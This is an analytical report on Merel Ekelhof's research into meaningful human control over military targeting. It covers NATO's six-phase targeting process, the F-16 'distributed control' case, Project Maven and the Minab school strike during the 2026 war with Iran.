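# Merel Ekelhof on meaningful human control in the military targeting process

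## Ekelhof's work and the dispute over "meaningful human control"

Merel Ekelhof is a Dutch researcher who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence and autonomous technology. She argues that diplomats and campaigners who want to regulate autonomous weapons focus on the operator and the weapon, and therefore on the last moments before an attack. Armed forces make many of the important decisions much earlier, in a long planning process called targeting, and she wants the debate about human control to start there.

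The term "autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. States still dispute the exact definition, and small differences in wording change which weapons it covers. The Pentagon's definition, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that a supervising operator can override, as long as they can choose and engage targets without further input. It excludes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that an operator has picked. Ekelhof once defined autonomous weapons as *offensive* systems that select and eliminate targets without human control, as quoted in an article carried by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. Her definition excludes an automatic gun that defends a ship against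 missiles, which the Pentagon's may well include.

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework agreement through which they prohibit or restrict particular weapons. In November 2013, its members agreed by consensus to begin talks the following year (Human Rights Watch, 2014). A coalition of non-governmental organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London seven months earlier. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) concedes that discussions under a weapons convention will naturally focus on weapons, but she thinks the challenges of the technology call for a different approach.

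Whatever the CCW decides, the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) already binds anyone who launches an attack. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate:

- *Distinction*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the cornerstone of this law, obliges the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.
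- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attackers must expect it to harm civilians excessively, compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- *Precautions in attack* include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choosing means and methods that limit harm to civilians, calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and giving civilians effective warning where circumstances permit.

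Distinction and proportionality require a new judgement in each case, so nobody can settle them when a weapon is manufactured. Struyk and Ekelhof (2014) stressed this need for case-by-case judgement in *Killer Robots* and doubted that programmers could ever write such judgements into software.

### A phrase with no agreed content

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on limiting the harm from weapons. Its April 2013 commentary on British government policy, *Killer Robots*, called for a legal duty to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Heather Roff, an American scholar who later developed the idea with Article 36's head, Richard Moyes, credits Moyes with the phrase. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written about a decade later, Roff recalls that Moyes privately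 called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Vagueness was useful for that purpose, but it also left the phrase open to different readings. By 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had noticed that people were repeating the phrase without the words "over individual attacks", so listeners could take it to mean control over the weapon system, each attack, or the weapon's "critical functions".

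The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses that last term for a weapon's functions of selecting and attacking targets. Ekelhof dates it to a 2016 ICRC expert meeting, though UNIDIR was already using the phrase in 2014. The term identifies the functions that worry people, but it does not by itself specify how much control people should keep over them.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes (2016) try to specify what meaningful human control requires. They begin with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense. From these premises they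 develop requirements for the technology, the user's information, timely human action and accountability, which they distribute across the periods before, during and after the use of force. They put most emphasis on the period during the use of force, and argue that control must be exercised at the tactical level because that is the lowest level at which a person must apply the law. In their view, orders from a higher commander cannot replace this control, and a weapon may not proceed from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

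They admit that nobody has defined how large an "attack" is in space or time. This gap is serious because a duty to control each attack is strict if an attack means one strike on one building, but quite loose if it means several hours of strikes across a district.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then both at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked from weapons that armed forces already had. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they insist that any usable concept must fit existing practice. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows the target only through sensors and processors, and relies on computers to guide the missile. They still count this as meaningful human control.

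The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) restates its policy that designers must leave room for this judgment whenever a commander or operator uses such a weapon. The wording dates from 2012, and CNAS (2023) describes it as central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the reference to human judgement but complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to resolve the older text's ambiguities.

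| Formulation | What people should control | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Each individual attack | Adequate information about the context, a positive action by an operator, accountability |
| Roff and Moyes | Each attack, at the tactical level, with supporting controls before and after | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely action and a chance to intervene; accountability |
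| Horowitz and Scharre | The use of the weapon | Informed, conscious decisions; enough information to ensure lawfulness; a tested weapon and trained operators |
| US Department of Defense | The use of force | "Appropriate" human judgement by commanders and operators, at no stated level |
| ICRC | The weapon's critical functions | A focus on selecting and attacking targets |

The fuller versions of "meaningful human control" all require a person who understands the target, the weapon and the surroundings, acts on that understanding, and can answer for the result. Ekelhof compared several such formulations in a blog post of August 2018, *Autonomous weapons*, and judged most of the disputes to be marginal. Roff thinks that the American phrase and "meaningful human control" are equivalent, given what the law requires.

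Whether the concept adds anything to that law is less settled. Horowitz and Scharre describe one camp that treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons, meant to ensure that soldiers can follow the existing rules. A more demanding camp treats it as a separate rule, so a weapon that satisfied every other rule would still be illegal if it failed this one. This camp has to explain what the existing rules leave unsolved, and its main answer is accountability. If an otherwise lawful weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, perhaps no human is responsible. Some add that weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgement that a person ought to make even if a machine could do it lawfully. A critic at West Point replies in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* that the law already obliges attackers to gather information about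 the target and the weapon's effects, so listing this as an element of meaningful human control adds nothing.

Ekelhof complains that these discussions typically cover only the weapon and its operator at the time of use. This is only partly fair to Roff and Moyes, who discuss design, training and command structures and expect different people to act at different points. Roff has since insisted that the concept never meant physical control over a weapon. Ekelhof disagrees with them more sharply about what decisions higher up can achieve. Roff and Moyes cite the rule on precautions, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and infer that humans must exercise judgement for each attack. But that wording also covers planners, whom Ekelhof thinks the debate has overlooked.

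### From campaign to targeting research

Ekelhof entered the debate as a campaigner. In November 2013 she and Miriam Struyk, programme director at the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX), published *Killer robots* (2013) in a Dutch foreign affairs journal. Ekelhof was a master's student and an intern at the organisation at about that time. Their longer report, *Deadly Decisions* (2014), set out eight objections to fully autonomous weapons, including the ethics of letting machines kill, easier decisions to go to war, gaps in accountability and the spread of the weapons to other users. PAX had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought a pre-emptive ban. In PAX's *Stop killer robots while we still can*, Struyk wrote that she hoped the report would underline the urgency of such a ban before the first CCW meeting in May 2014.

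Ekelhof and Struyk wrote there that even with armed drones, one or more people made the final decision to use lethal force. Four years later, Ekelhof questioned whether military practice involves a single final decision of that kind.

The research behind this change began in early 2015 as a doctorate at VU Amsterdam. The Dutch government told parliament that its foreign and defence ministries were funding it because the cabinet considered meaningful human control important. In an early paper from the project, *Complications of a Common Language*, Ekelhof (2017) examined the most widely used definition of autonomous weapons, which describes them as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. *Deadly Decisions* contains nearly the same definition. Ekelhof argued that its main terms ("autonomy", "target selection and attack", "human intervention") mean different things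 to the lawyers, engineers, diplomats and soldiers who use them, even though the definition seems clear. She did not propose a better one, but offered the article as a guide for people joining the debate.

The later work built on her point about the word "targeting". In the international debate, speakers mostly use it to mean target recognition, which is a weapon's ability to tell a combatant from a civilian. Soldiers use it to mean a planning process, of which recognition in the field is a small part. A diplomat and a military planner could therefore both accept the sentence "a human must select the target" but understand it differently. The diplomat may picture an operator checking an image on a screen, while the planner may picture a staff that analysed a building last week and put it on a list. A treaty containing that sentence would leave them free to do different things.

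In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (*Naval War College Review*, 2018), Ekelhof went through the six phases of NATO's targeting process and proposed shifting the debate from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting. Mark Roorda, whom she cites, had already argued in *NATO's targeting process* (2015) that this process could secure human control over autonomous weapons, and had thanked Ekelhof for comments. The August 2018 blog post applied her approach to an F-16 strike and introduced the term "distributed control". She developed this argument further in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), and in her thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), which earned her a doctorate from VU Amsterdam on 20 December 2019.

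Ekelhof also led research on AI and autonomy at UNIDIR, then managed AI innovation at the Dutch defence ministry. In September 2020 she moved to the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as its first foreign exchange officer, working on AI governance, ethics and international partnerships (JAIC, 2020). The Lieber Institute's *Dr Merel Ekelhof* page lists a later post on the US defence department's approach to responsible AI.

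### Fifty practitioners and a ministry's clearance

Ekelhof thought an account based only on NATO's published targeting doctrine would be of little use, since by its own terms the doctrine "requires judgment in application". She therefore attended conferences and targeting courses, took part in wargames, and observed simulations and exercises. She also held formal interviews and informal conversations with more than fifty practitioners, including commanders, operators, intelligence officers, legal advisers, specialists in preparing targets, and "weaponeers", who match weapons to targets. During this research she qualified as a NATO targeteer.

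This kind of fieldwork is good evidence of how the people inside a process divide up the work, which outsiders rarely see, but weaker evidence of how well the process performs under pressure or how often its checks fail. Most of the interviewees are also anonymous, although Ekelhof offers, on request, an overview of the offices she consulted. One striking figure, that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, comes from an interview with one unnamed Pentagon specialist, so other researchers cannot ask that person what the estimate counted.

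The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared the 2018 article for public release. Readers cannot tell whether the clearance changed anything. The funding could have influenced the research in either direction. A defence ministry has reason to like the conclusion that military procedure is a sound starting point for thinking about control. But the Dutch government had also adopted "meaningful human control" as its position, and Ekelhof concluded that the concept was neither the only nor necessarily the best way to describe the human role.

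Ekelhof's evidence is also mostly Western. She describes NATO's process, takes most of her technological examples from the United States, and leaves out Chinese and Russian developments because she found too few reliable sources. Any CCW agreement would also have to cover states outside NATO, whose armed forces may plan attacks quite differently.

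## Where targets are chosen: the six phases of targeting

NATO's published doctrine divides joint targeting into six phases, and Ekelhof organises the 2018 article around them. Before the first phase begins, the North Atlantic Council, where each member state has a permanent representative, decides that the alliance should intervene and sets the political objectives. It also approves *target sets*, which are broad categories such as air defences, ballistic missiles or supply depots. The joint force commander, the officer who runs the campaign, must seek approval to go outside those categories.

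| Phase | Who decides | What they decide | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Joint force commander, together with the land, air, maritime and special operations commanders | What the campaign should achieve, and within which limits | Concrete tasks and restrictions, including limits on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Staffs analyse and propose; the joint force commander approves | Which targets are eligible, and in what order of importance | A prioritised list of targets |
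| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists recommend | Which lethal or non-lethal means suit each target | A recommended mix of means and an estimate of civilian harm |
| 4. Commander's decision | Joint force commander | Final approval of targets and means | Assignments to the component commanders, with any restrictions |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Component commanders and their planners | How to carry out each mission | The action itself, and reports about it |
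| 6. Assessment | Staff who evaluate results | Whether the operation worked and was lawful | Findings that feed back into phase 1 |

In practice the phases overlap, and staffs move back and forth between them. All of them depend on the objectives set in phase 1, which Ekelhof admits may be vague because the political mandate behind them often is. She quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people caught up in the daily routine can lose sight of the objectives and fall into "blind target servicing", working through targets without a strategy.

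Phase 3 includes two calculations that people often confuse. *Weaponeering* determines the type and quantity of weapons, or the non-lethal means, needed to produce the desired effect. *Collateral damage estimation* predicts the unintended harm an attack would do to civilians, civilian objects and the environment. The commander needs this estimate to judge proportionality. Planners were already using software for both calculations in 2018.

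Forces do not launch or drop any weapons until phase 5, when tactical planners repeat the earlier steps in finer detail, take the precautions that the law requires, and send out the mission. The debate on autonomous weapons concentrates on this phase. After the mission, assessors can fairly easily see whether a bomb hit the right coordinates, but they may need people on the ground to find out whether it killed civilians. Feedback after an air campaign may therefore be poorest on whether civilians died, which is the most important legal question.

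### How a target gets onto the list

Ekelhof examines phase 2 most closely because she thinks armed forces actually select targets in this phase. The phase has five functions, which staff can hardly separate in practice.

The first is *target analysis*. Staff study the enemy as a set of connected systems and look for weak points where an action would have the effect the commander wants. In Ekelhof's example, bombing the wrong part of an oil refinery could start a fire that endangers the population and wrecks the plant beyond repair. The attackers may also end up paying for the damage; as an experienced targeting officer told her, "you buy what you break". They could disable the refinery by non-lethal means instead, but they would need someone who knows refineries and someone who knows non-lethal targeting, which is a rare skill in NATO.

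Such an analysis can take many months, so it should begin in peacetime. But governments find it politically awkward to draw up target studies of countries they are not fighting. Ekelhof writes that NATO members have repeatedly overestimated their capacity and used up their prepared targets within days or weeks. This happened in the Balkan wars of the late 1990s, in the 2011 Libya campaign and at the start of operations against Islamic State.

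In the next step, *vetting*, staff check that the intelligence behind a target is correct and that the target does for the enemy what the analysts think it does. They have to keep checking because the use of a place can change. Fighters may turn a hospital into a command centre and leave a week later, and local people may then start to move back in. Ekelhof warns that skipping this step could lead to mistaken attacks and breaches of the law of armed conflict.

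In *validation*, staff ask whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. They also consider the target's political or cultural sensitivity, the likely harm to civilians, and the consequences of not attacking it. They coordinate the plan with other operations, partly to avoid hitting their own side.

The land, air, maritime and special operations components then *nominate* validated targets for the joint target list. This master list holds every known target under consideration within the approved sets, but listing a target does not yet authorise an attack on it. Staff draw several narrower lists from it, including a restricted target list and a no-strike list.

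The last function is *prioritisation*. A working group reviews each target several times, and a coordination board then discusses it. The board typically includes legal, political and other advisers, representatives of the components and member states, and the commander. The commander approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it, for instance because the intelligence is insufficient. Approved targets go onto the joint prioritised target list, which is the basis for the rest of the process.

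### From autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting

The Red Cross attaches the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets to the weapon. In NATO's process, people select a target through analysis, review and a board decision, usually before anyone has chosen a weapon and sometimes when no weapon is used. Ekelhof infers that target selection is a function of the whole process, so software that does part of that work performs a critical function even if it is not part of a weapon. Ekelhof concludes that states should discuss autonomous *targeting*.

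The point about the word "selection" is sound, but the order of events is slightly less clear than the inference suggests. By Ekelhof's own account, the prioritised list already includes a proposal for lethal or non-lethal means and the name of the component responsible. A larger problem is that the weapon may still make a selection of its own. If a commander approves "enemy armour in this valley" and sends a weapon that searches the valley for tanks, the staff have selected a category and an area, but the weapon still selects the vehicle. The earlier human choice limits the weapon's choice but does not replace it. Ekelhof has therefore found a second place where control matters, but has not shown that campaigners were wrong to worry about the weapon's selection.

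Roorda had drawn a more permissive conclusion from the same doctrine in 2015. He argued that in many situations forces could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if they followed similar steps and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapons.

Ekelhof limits her case by leaving out systems used in self-defence, such as the Phalanx gun on ships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome. Her reason is fair, since nobody runs an elaborate targeting process when a missile is already on its way. But these systems have given armed forces decades of experience with machines that detect, track and engage targets on their own. Ekelhof mentions in a note that investigations into how a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 over Iraq in 2003 remain relevant.

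She also sets aside most of *dynamic targeting*, the compressed version of the process for targets that appear too late for the deliberate one. She says that it consists of the same steps and that much of her analysis applies to it, but concedes that autonomous technology raises distinct issues there. Those issues are central to the dispute, because a weapon that finds its own targets is most useful against things that move or appear unexpectedly. Her argument is weaker for a mobile target such as a truck than for a fixed one such as a refinery, because the months of analysis and the board meetings shrink or disappear.

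### Why software for analysts could matter as much as armed machines

If armed forces select targets largely in phase 2, the people who dominate that phase, mostly intelligence staff, deserve attention. Intelligence contributes to every phase and often decides the outcome, which is enough for Ekelhof's argument even if the estimate of 85 to 90 per cent is wrong.

The Pentagon was also introducing AI into intelligence work. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven, whose first task was to apply machine learning to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, told Ekelhof that analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the material and that a single drone's video feed occupied at least three people. Shanahan had an interest in justifying the project, but nobody seriously disputed the backlog. Maven began by picking out and labelling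 relevant activity in the footage, so that analysts did not have to count objects and type the results into a spreadsheet. Shanahan expected to go much further, and one likely next step was automating the analysis of whole target systems.

Ekelhof argues that such tools shape what the human decision-maker sees, although diplomats tended to ignore them because they release no weapon. Software that sorts video determines which parts an analyst watches, and a label such as "weapon" or "hostile intent" affects how the analyst interprets a picture. She expected that later systems might suggest specific targets. A person would still approve each one, but from a selection the software had made and using information it had filtered. She thought this influence on the list of approved targets could matter as much as automating weapon release, "potentially even more so".

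The reviewer may also succumb to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Ekelhof also raises the opposite danger, that people mistrust a useful system. Her 2018 article includes no experiments on either, so it shows only that both risks are plausible. Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 indicate how much checking was still necessary. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

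Ekelhof cites research on drones as evidence that the wider process affects civilians. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research institute, studied operational data from US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan and concluded that preventing civilian casualties depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, as well as on the aircraft. Drones could watch a target for a long time, among other advantages, but forces that neglected the rest of the process still put civilians at greater risk. Because these drones were remotely piloted, the finding applies to autonomous systems only by analogy. CNA (2018) drew this analogy in a study of lethal autonomous weapons, arguing from recent battlefield experience that human control over the "trigger pull" alone would not adequately protect civilians.

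Ekelhof thinks the software could increase human control by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield and revealing connections that people would miss. It also changes people's jobs more than it removes them. Keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, for example, can take up to 168 people. But she worries that choices made early in the process, including those made by software developers, limit what everyone later in the process can control, and that responsibility may shift to people whom nobody thought to hold accountable. She predicted that if states did not think this through, they could lose control to an unacceptable degree, and that a major war might lead them to abandon whatever restraint they had promised.

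### Maven at war

Ekelhof returned to the subject in "AI is changing the battlefield, but perhaps not how you think", a chapter in the *Research handbook on warfare and artificial intelligence* (2024) that covers targeting law in practice and the growing military use of AI. Other scholars have also argued for widening the debate. A later law article, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urges regulators and armed forces to look beyond autonomous weapons to decision-support systems, software that sorts data, flags objects or proposes targets for people to approve.

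Maven has become the best-known system of this kind. In early 2024 a US Central Command official said it had helped identify targets for particular air strikes. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes this as the first such public declaration by the US military. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now covers several of Ekelhof's phases on one screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can pick a target the software has detected, compare ranked options for striking it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff previously moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

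The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck after 38 days, or about 340 a day. Israel's bombing of Gaza in October 2023, one of the heaviest air campaigns of the century, averaged roughly 478 targets a day over its first 23 days. Airwars calculates that American and Israeli forces together hit more than twice as many a day in the first four days of the war against Iran. Israel also claimed to have hit 1,600 targets in Lebanon on a single day in September 2024.

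This was not a NATO operation. The NATO doctrine Ekelhof describes allows commanders to target political leaders only by non-kinetic means, whereas the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Still, the campaign is the largest public test so far of her forecast, and she was right about capacity, as the old problem of running out of prepared targets seems to have gone.

Whether people gained control as well depends on how armed forces use the time that the software saves. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Reversing those proportions could make vetting much better. But the CSIS guide reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Targeting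 this way is faster and needs fewer staff, but it leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He also complained that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, which is close to the Air Force's old warning about blind target servicing.

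An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, defends Israel's AI systems by arguing that the army uses them only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which people corroborate the information and lawyers review the attack. In Ekelhof's view, much of the selection happens in that early stage, so confining the systems to it offers little reassurance. The later review is a safeguard only if the reviewers have information that did not come from the same source.

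### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. Klare puts the dead at more than 170, most of them children; a UN mission counted 157. The building had once belonged to a military base. A cruise missile flying to coordinates that people have approved is not an autonomous weapon, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike.

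The error was in vetting. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst noticed the change of use in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays these details from US press reports on the Pentagon's inquiry (*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026). Σγούρδου (2026), summarising a CNN investigation for HuffPost Greece, adds that military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the database.

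Officials first blamed people, telling The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, the inquiry's reported findings included over-reliance on AI alongside bad intelligence and outdated images. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Relying on the software for a warning it never gave is a less obvious form of automation bias than the usual example of an officer who clicks "approve" on a bad recommendation.

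EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. Lawmakers say that Central Command has held an initial version since April, according to KEYT, an American broadcaster. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but on Ekelhof's account that would settle very little, because the person making that decision could only judge what the earlier stages had supplied.

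The Minab strike also exposes a weakness in the process Ekelhof describes. She says that spreading decisions over many people creates several opportunities for checks and balances. But if the analyst, the lawyer, the board and the commander all consult the same outdated record, their approvals amount to a single check. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

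The approval steps failed in at least one case, with terrible results. It is less clear that speed caused the failure. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance, and the crucial note had been in the wrong system for almost seven years. One strike among 13,000 also doesn't establish an error rate. The most useful figure would be the share of proposed targets that human reviewers rejected, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

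Central Command has responded with tighter procedures and more AI, which it now uses to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts favour automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to examine. This would draw on information from outside the military's databases and could give human reviewers the kind of added control Ekelhof hoped for in 2018.

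## Who controls an air strike: the F-16 case and distributed control

If staff make the important choices long before an attack, the person who releases the weapon may have little left to decide. In her 2018 blog post, adapted from a draft of *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof tested this idea on a strike by an ordinary crewed aircraft, with no autonomous weapon involved. She chose this case because diplomats and campaigners usually talk about *maintaining* human control, which assumes that armed forces already have it. If they do, a routine mission should show what that control looks like.

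### A night strike on a military compound

An F-16 carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. The target is a military compound that staff have already vetted and approved. It is night, with cloud cover and heavy rain.

Before take-off, the pilot studies a target package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact aim points, the recommended weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians. In this case the estimate is low, provided the mission follows the agreed measures for limiting that harm. Other people produced all of this information, and the pilot cannot independently check most of it.

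The pilot then works through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This sequence comes from dynamic targeting, but Ekelhof also applies it to a planned strike because conditions can change after the planners have finished.

In the *find* step, the pilot mostly navigates, flying towards the programmed coordinates until the aircraft enters the "weapon's envelope", the area from which the bomb can reach the target. In the *fix* step, a crew would normally use its sensors to identify the target. In this weather, the pilot typically does not confirm it by sight and relies instead on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the staff's earlier validation. *Tracking* a compound takes little effort because it does not move.

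*Target* is the step for weighing the law, the danger to civilians and the risk to friendly forces. Staff have already done this, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's impact course, angle and velocity. When the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low, commanders often let the pilot strike without requesting approval.

In the *engage* step, the pilot waits for a computer to suggest the best moment to release the bomb and presses the release switch. Aircrew call this "pickling". The bomb then guides itself. In the last step, *assess*, the pilot may be able to report only whether the bomb hit, and others may have to collect more information about its effects.

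The pilot decides how to fly to the right place and whether to press the switch when the computer prompts it, but never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis. Ekelhof drew most of this from interviews, because little published work describes what aircrew do at this level.

### Two answers to the "fire button" test

The F-16 pilot is uncomfortably similar to the person Article 36 describes, who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", and so has no real control.

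Ekelhof allows two answers to whether the pilot exercises meaningful human control. One is that the pilot does not, because pressing the weapon release button on cue is not an informed, conscious decision or the kind of judgement such control requires. The other is that the pilot does, because he or she decides to release the weapon based on what that particular weapon is expected to do to a known target. This second answer assumes that the briefing contained enough information to ensure that the attack was lawful.

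The second answer is more convincing. People can be aware of something they cannot see, and a pilot who has studied a good target package knows much more than someone obeying a light on a console. But the pilot passes only because the planners did their work well. On the first answer, too, whatever human control exists must lie with the planners.

Ekelhof doesn't choose between the answers. She suggests that asking about the operator may be the wrong question, and proposes asking how the military organisation as a whole can or cannot ensure meaningful human control over critical targeting decisions. An article from the Modern War Institute later made the same point about a scenario in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. The article points to the weapon's designers and to the campaign planner who authorised its use in that area.

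### The argument for distributed control

Ekelhof does not number her premises, but the argument has three:

1. In some routine missions that states accept, the operator makes little or no legal judgement.
2. Other people make the critical decisions, at earlier points in the process.
3. A standard that covers only the operator and the weapon misses those decisions.

Ekelhof concludes that people should judge human control across the whole targeting process. She uses the term *distributed control* for control spread over a range of individuals, "and sometimes technologies", working in different phases. In her account, several people make critical decisions at several points, whereas the usual picture of meaningful human control includes one ultimate decision, such as pulling a trigger.

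Ekelhof writes that the older concept of meaningful human control could still mark the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, but only if people apply it to this distributed process. She doesn't say where the threshold lies. This is a serious gap, because nearly every modern air strike involves distributed control, including bad ones such as the Minab strike. Distributed control describes how armed forces work, and it becomes a standard only when someone specifies how well each part must work.

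### Is the F-16 case typical?

The pilot looks passive in this case because the target is fixed, the weather hides it, the risk to civilians is low and the bomb needs no aiming. If the bomb were laser-guided, the crew might have to find the target by eye and point a laser at it. Ekelhof calls the mission one of several possible examples but gives no figures on how common such missions are. She also grants that a pilot's role in keeping an attack lawful may be very different in dynamic targeting, and that even in this case it is not negligible.

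Ekelhof replies that control remains distributed in those other missions, even if its form changes. She adds that a pilot on a dynamic mission may receive very little information and might not know the type of target or the reason for the attack. More freedom in the air therefore does not guarantee that the pilot understands the attack better.

The first premise needs only *some* accepted missions, so one good example is enough to support it. But one example cannot show how much of the control over air strikes planners have in general.

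### The bomb did not choose the compound

The second premise is true of the F-16 strike, where people selected the compound, but may be false of an autonomous weapon that makes the last selection itself.

Britain's Brimstone missile shows how small the difference can look. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini first consider a salvo of guided missiles fired at a specific line of enemy tanks. The missiles may divide the tanks among themselves, but the person who launched them has clearly chosen the targets. The Brimstone can also search a "kill box", an area marked out by an operator, and attack what it finds there. The operator must believe that the box contains valid targets, or the missile would be wasted. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini find a "missing link" between the human decision and the object the missile hits, though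 they admit that the case is borderline. They add that an early version, which worked only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let people select targets with a laser.

The best reply, which is this report's and not Ekelhof's, is that the F-16 case shows where to look for human decisions, even if guided bombs and autonomous weapons are not alike. Tracing the F-16 strike back through the targeting process leads to the people who chose the compound, while doing the same for the kill box leads to people who chose an area and a type of target, but to nobody who chose the particular vehicle. Ekelhof's approach can therefore reveal this difference, but it cannot settle whether the difference is acceptable.

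### Can planning replace control during the attack?

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize a position close to Ekelhof's, though they attribute it to the Dutch government and do not name her. On this "wider loop" view, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan the mission. They accept that the view may have some value in deliberate targeting, when planners know the target in advance, but find it largely unhelpful in dynamic targeting. They worry most about weapons like Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. During that time, civilians may appear, or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The state still has a duty to protect those civilians, but none of its agents can influence what happens to them.

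Bode and Watts (2021) reach a similar view in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems. They consider the interaction between operator and machine decisive and set three conditions for it: the operator must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The operator should also be able to abort. The F-16 pilot might well meet the first condition but does poorly on the second. This evidence applies only partly to Ekelhof's argument, because air defence crews face threats that have not gone through months of target development, and Bode and Watts contrast the point of use with the earlier stage of research and development rather than with target planning.

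Ekelhof answers that the use of a weapon is one part of the targeting cycle, and that different situations require different forms of control. This allows for strict control at the end of the cycle but doesn't require it. The legal duty to call off an unlawful attack gives a firmer answer, though she doesn't offer that one in the post either. Attackers cannot fulfil this duty through planning alone, because someone, not necessarily the pilot, has to be able to receive new information and act on it while the attack is under way.

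### Who answers for a mistake?

Spreading control over many people may leave nobody responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this could happen with an autonomous weapon. The commander can say that the weapon behaved unpredictably, while the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed it can all point to their limited roles. Convicting someone of a war crime requires proof of intent or knowledge, and perhaps none of them had either. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that making the state pay compensation would not solve the problem, because it would repair harm without punishing individuals as criminal trials do.

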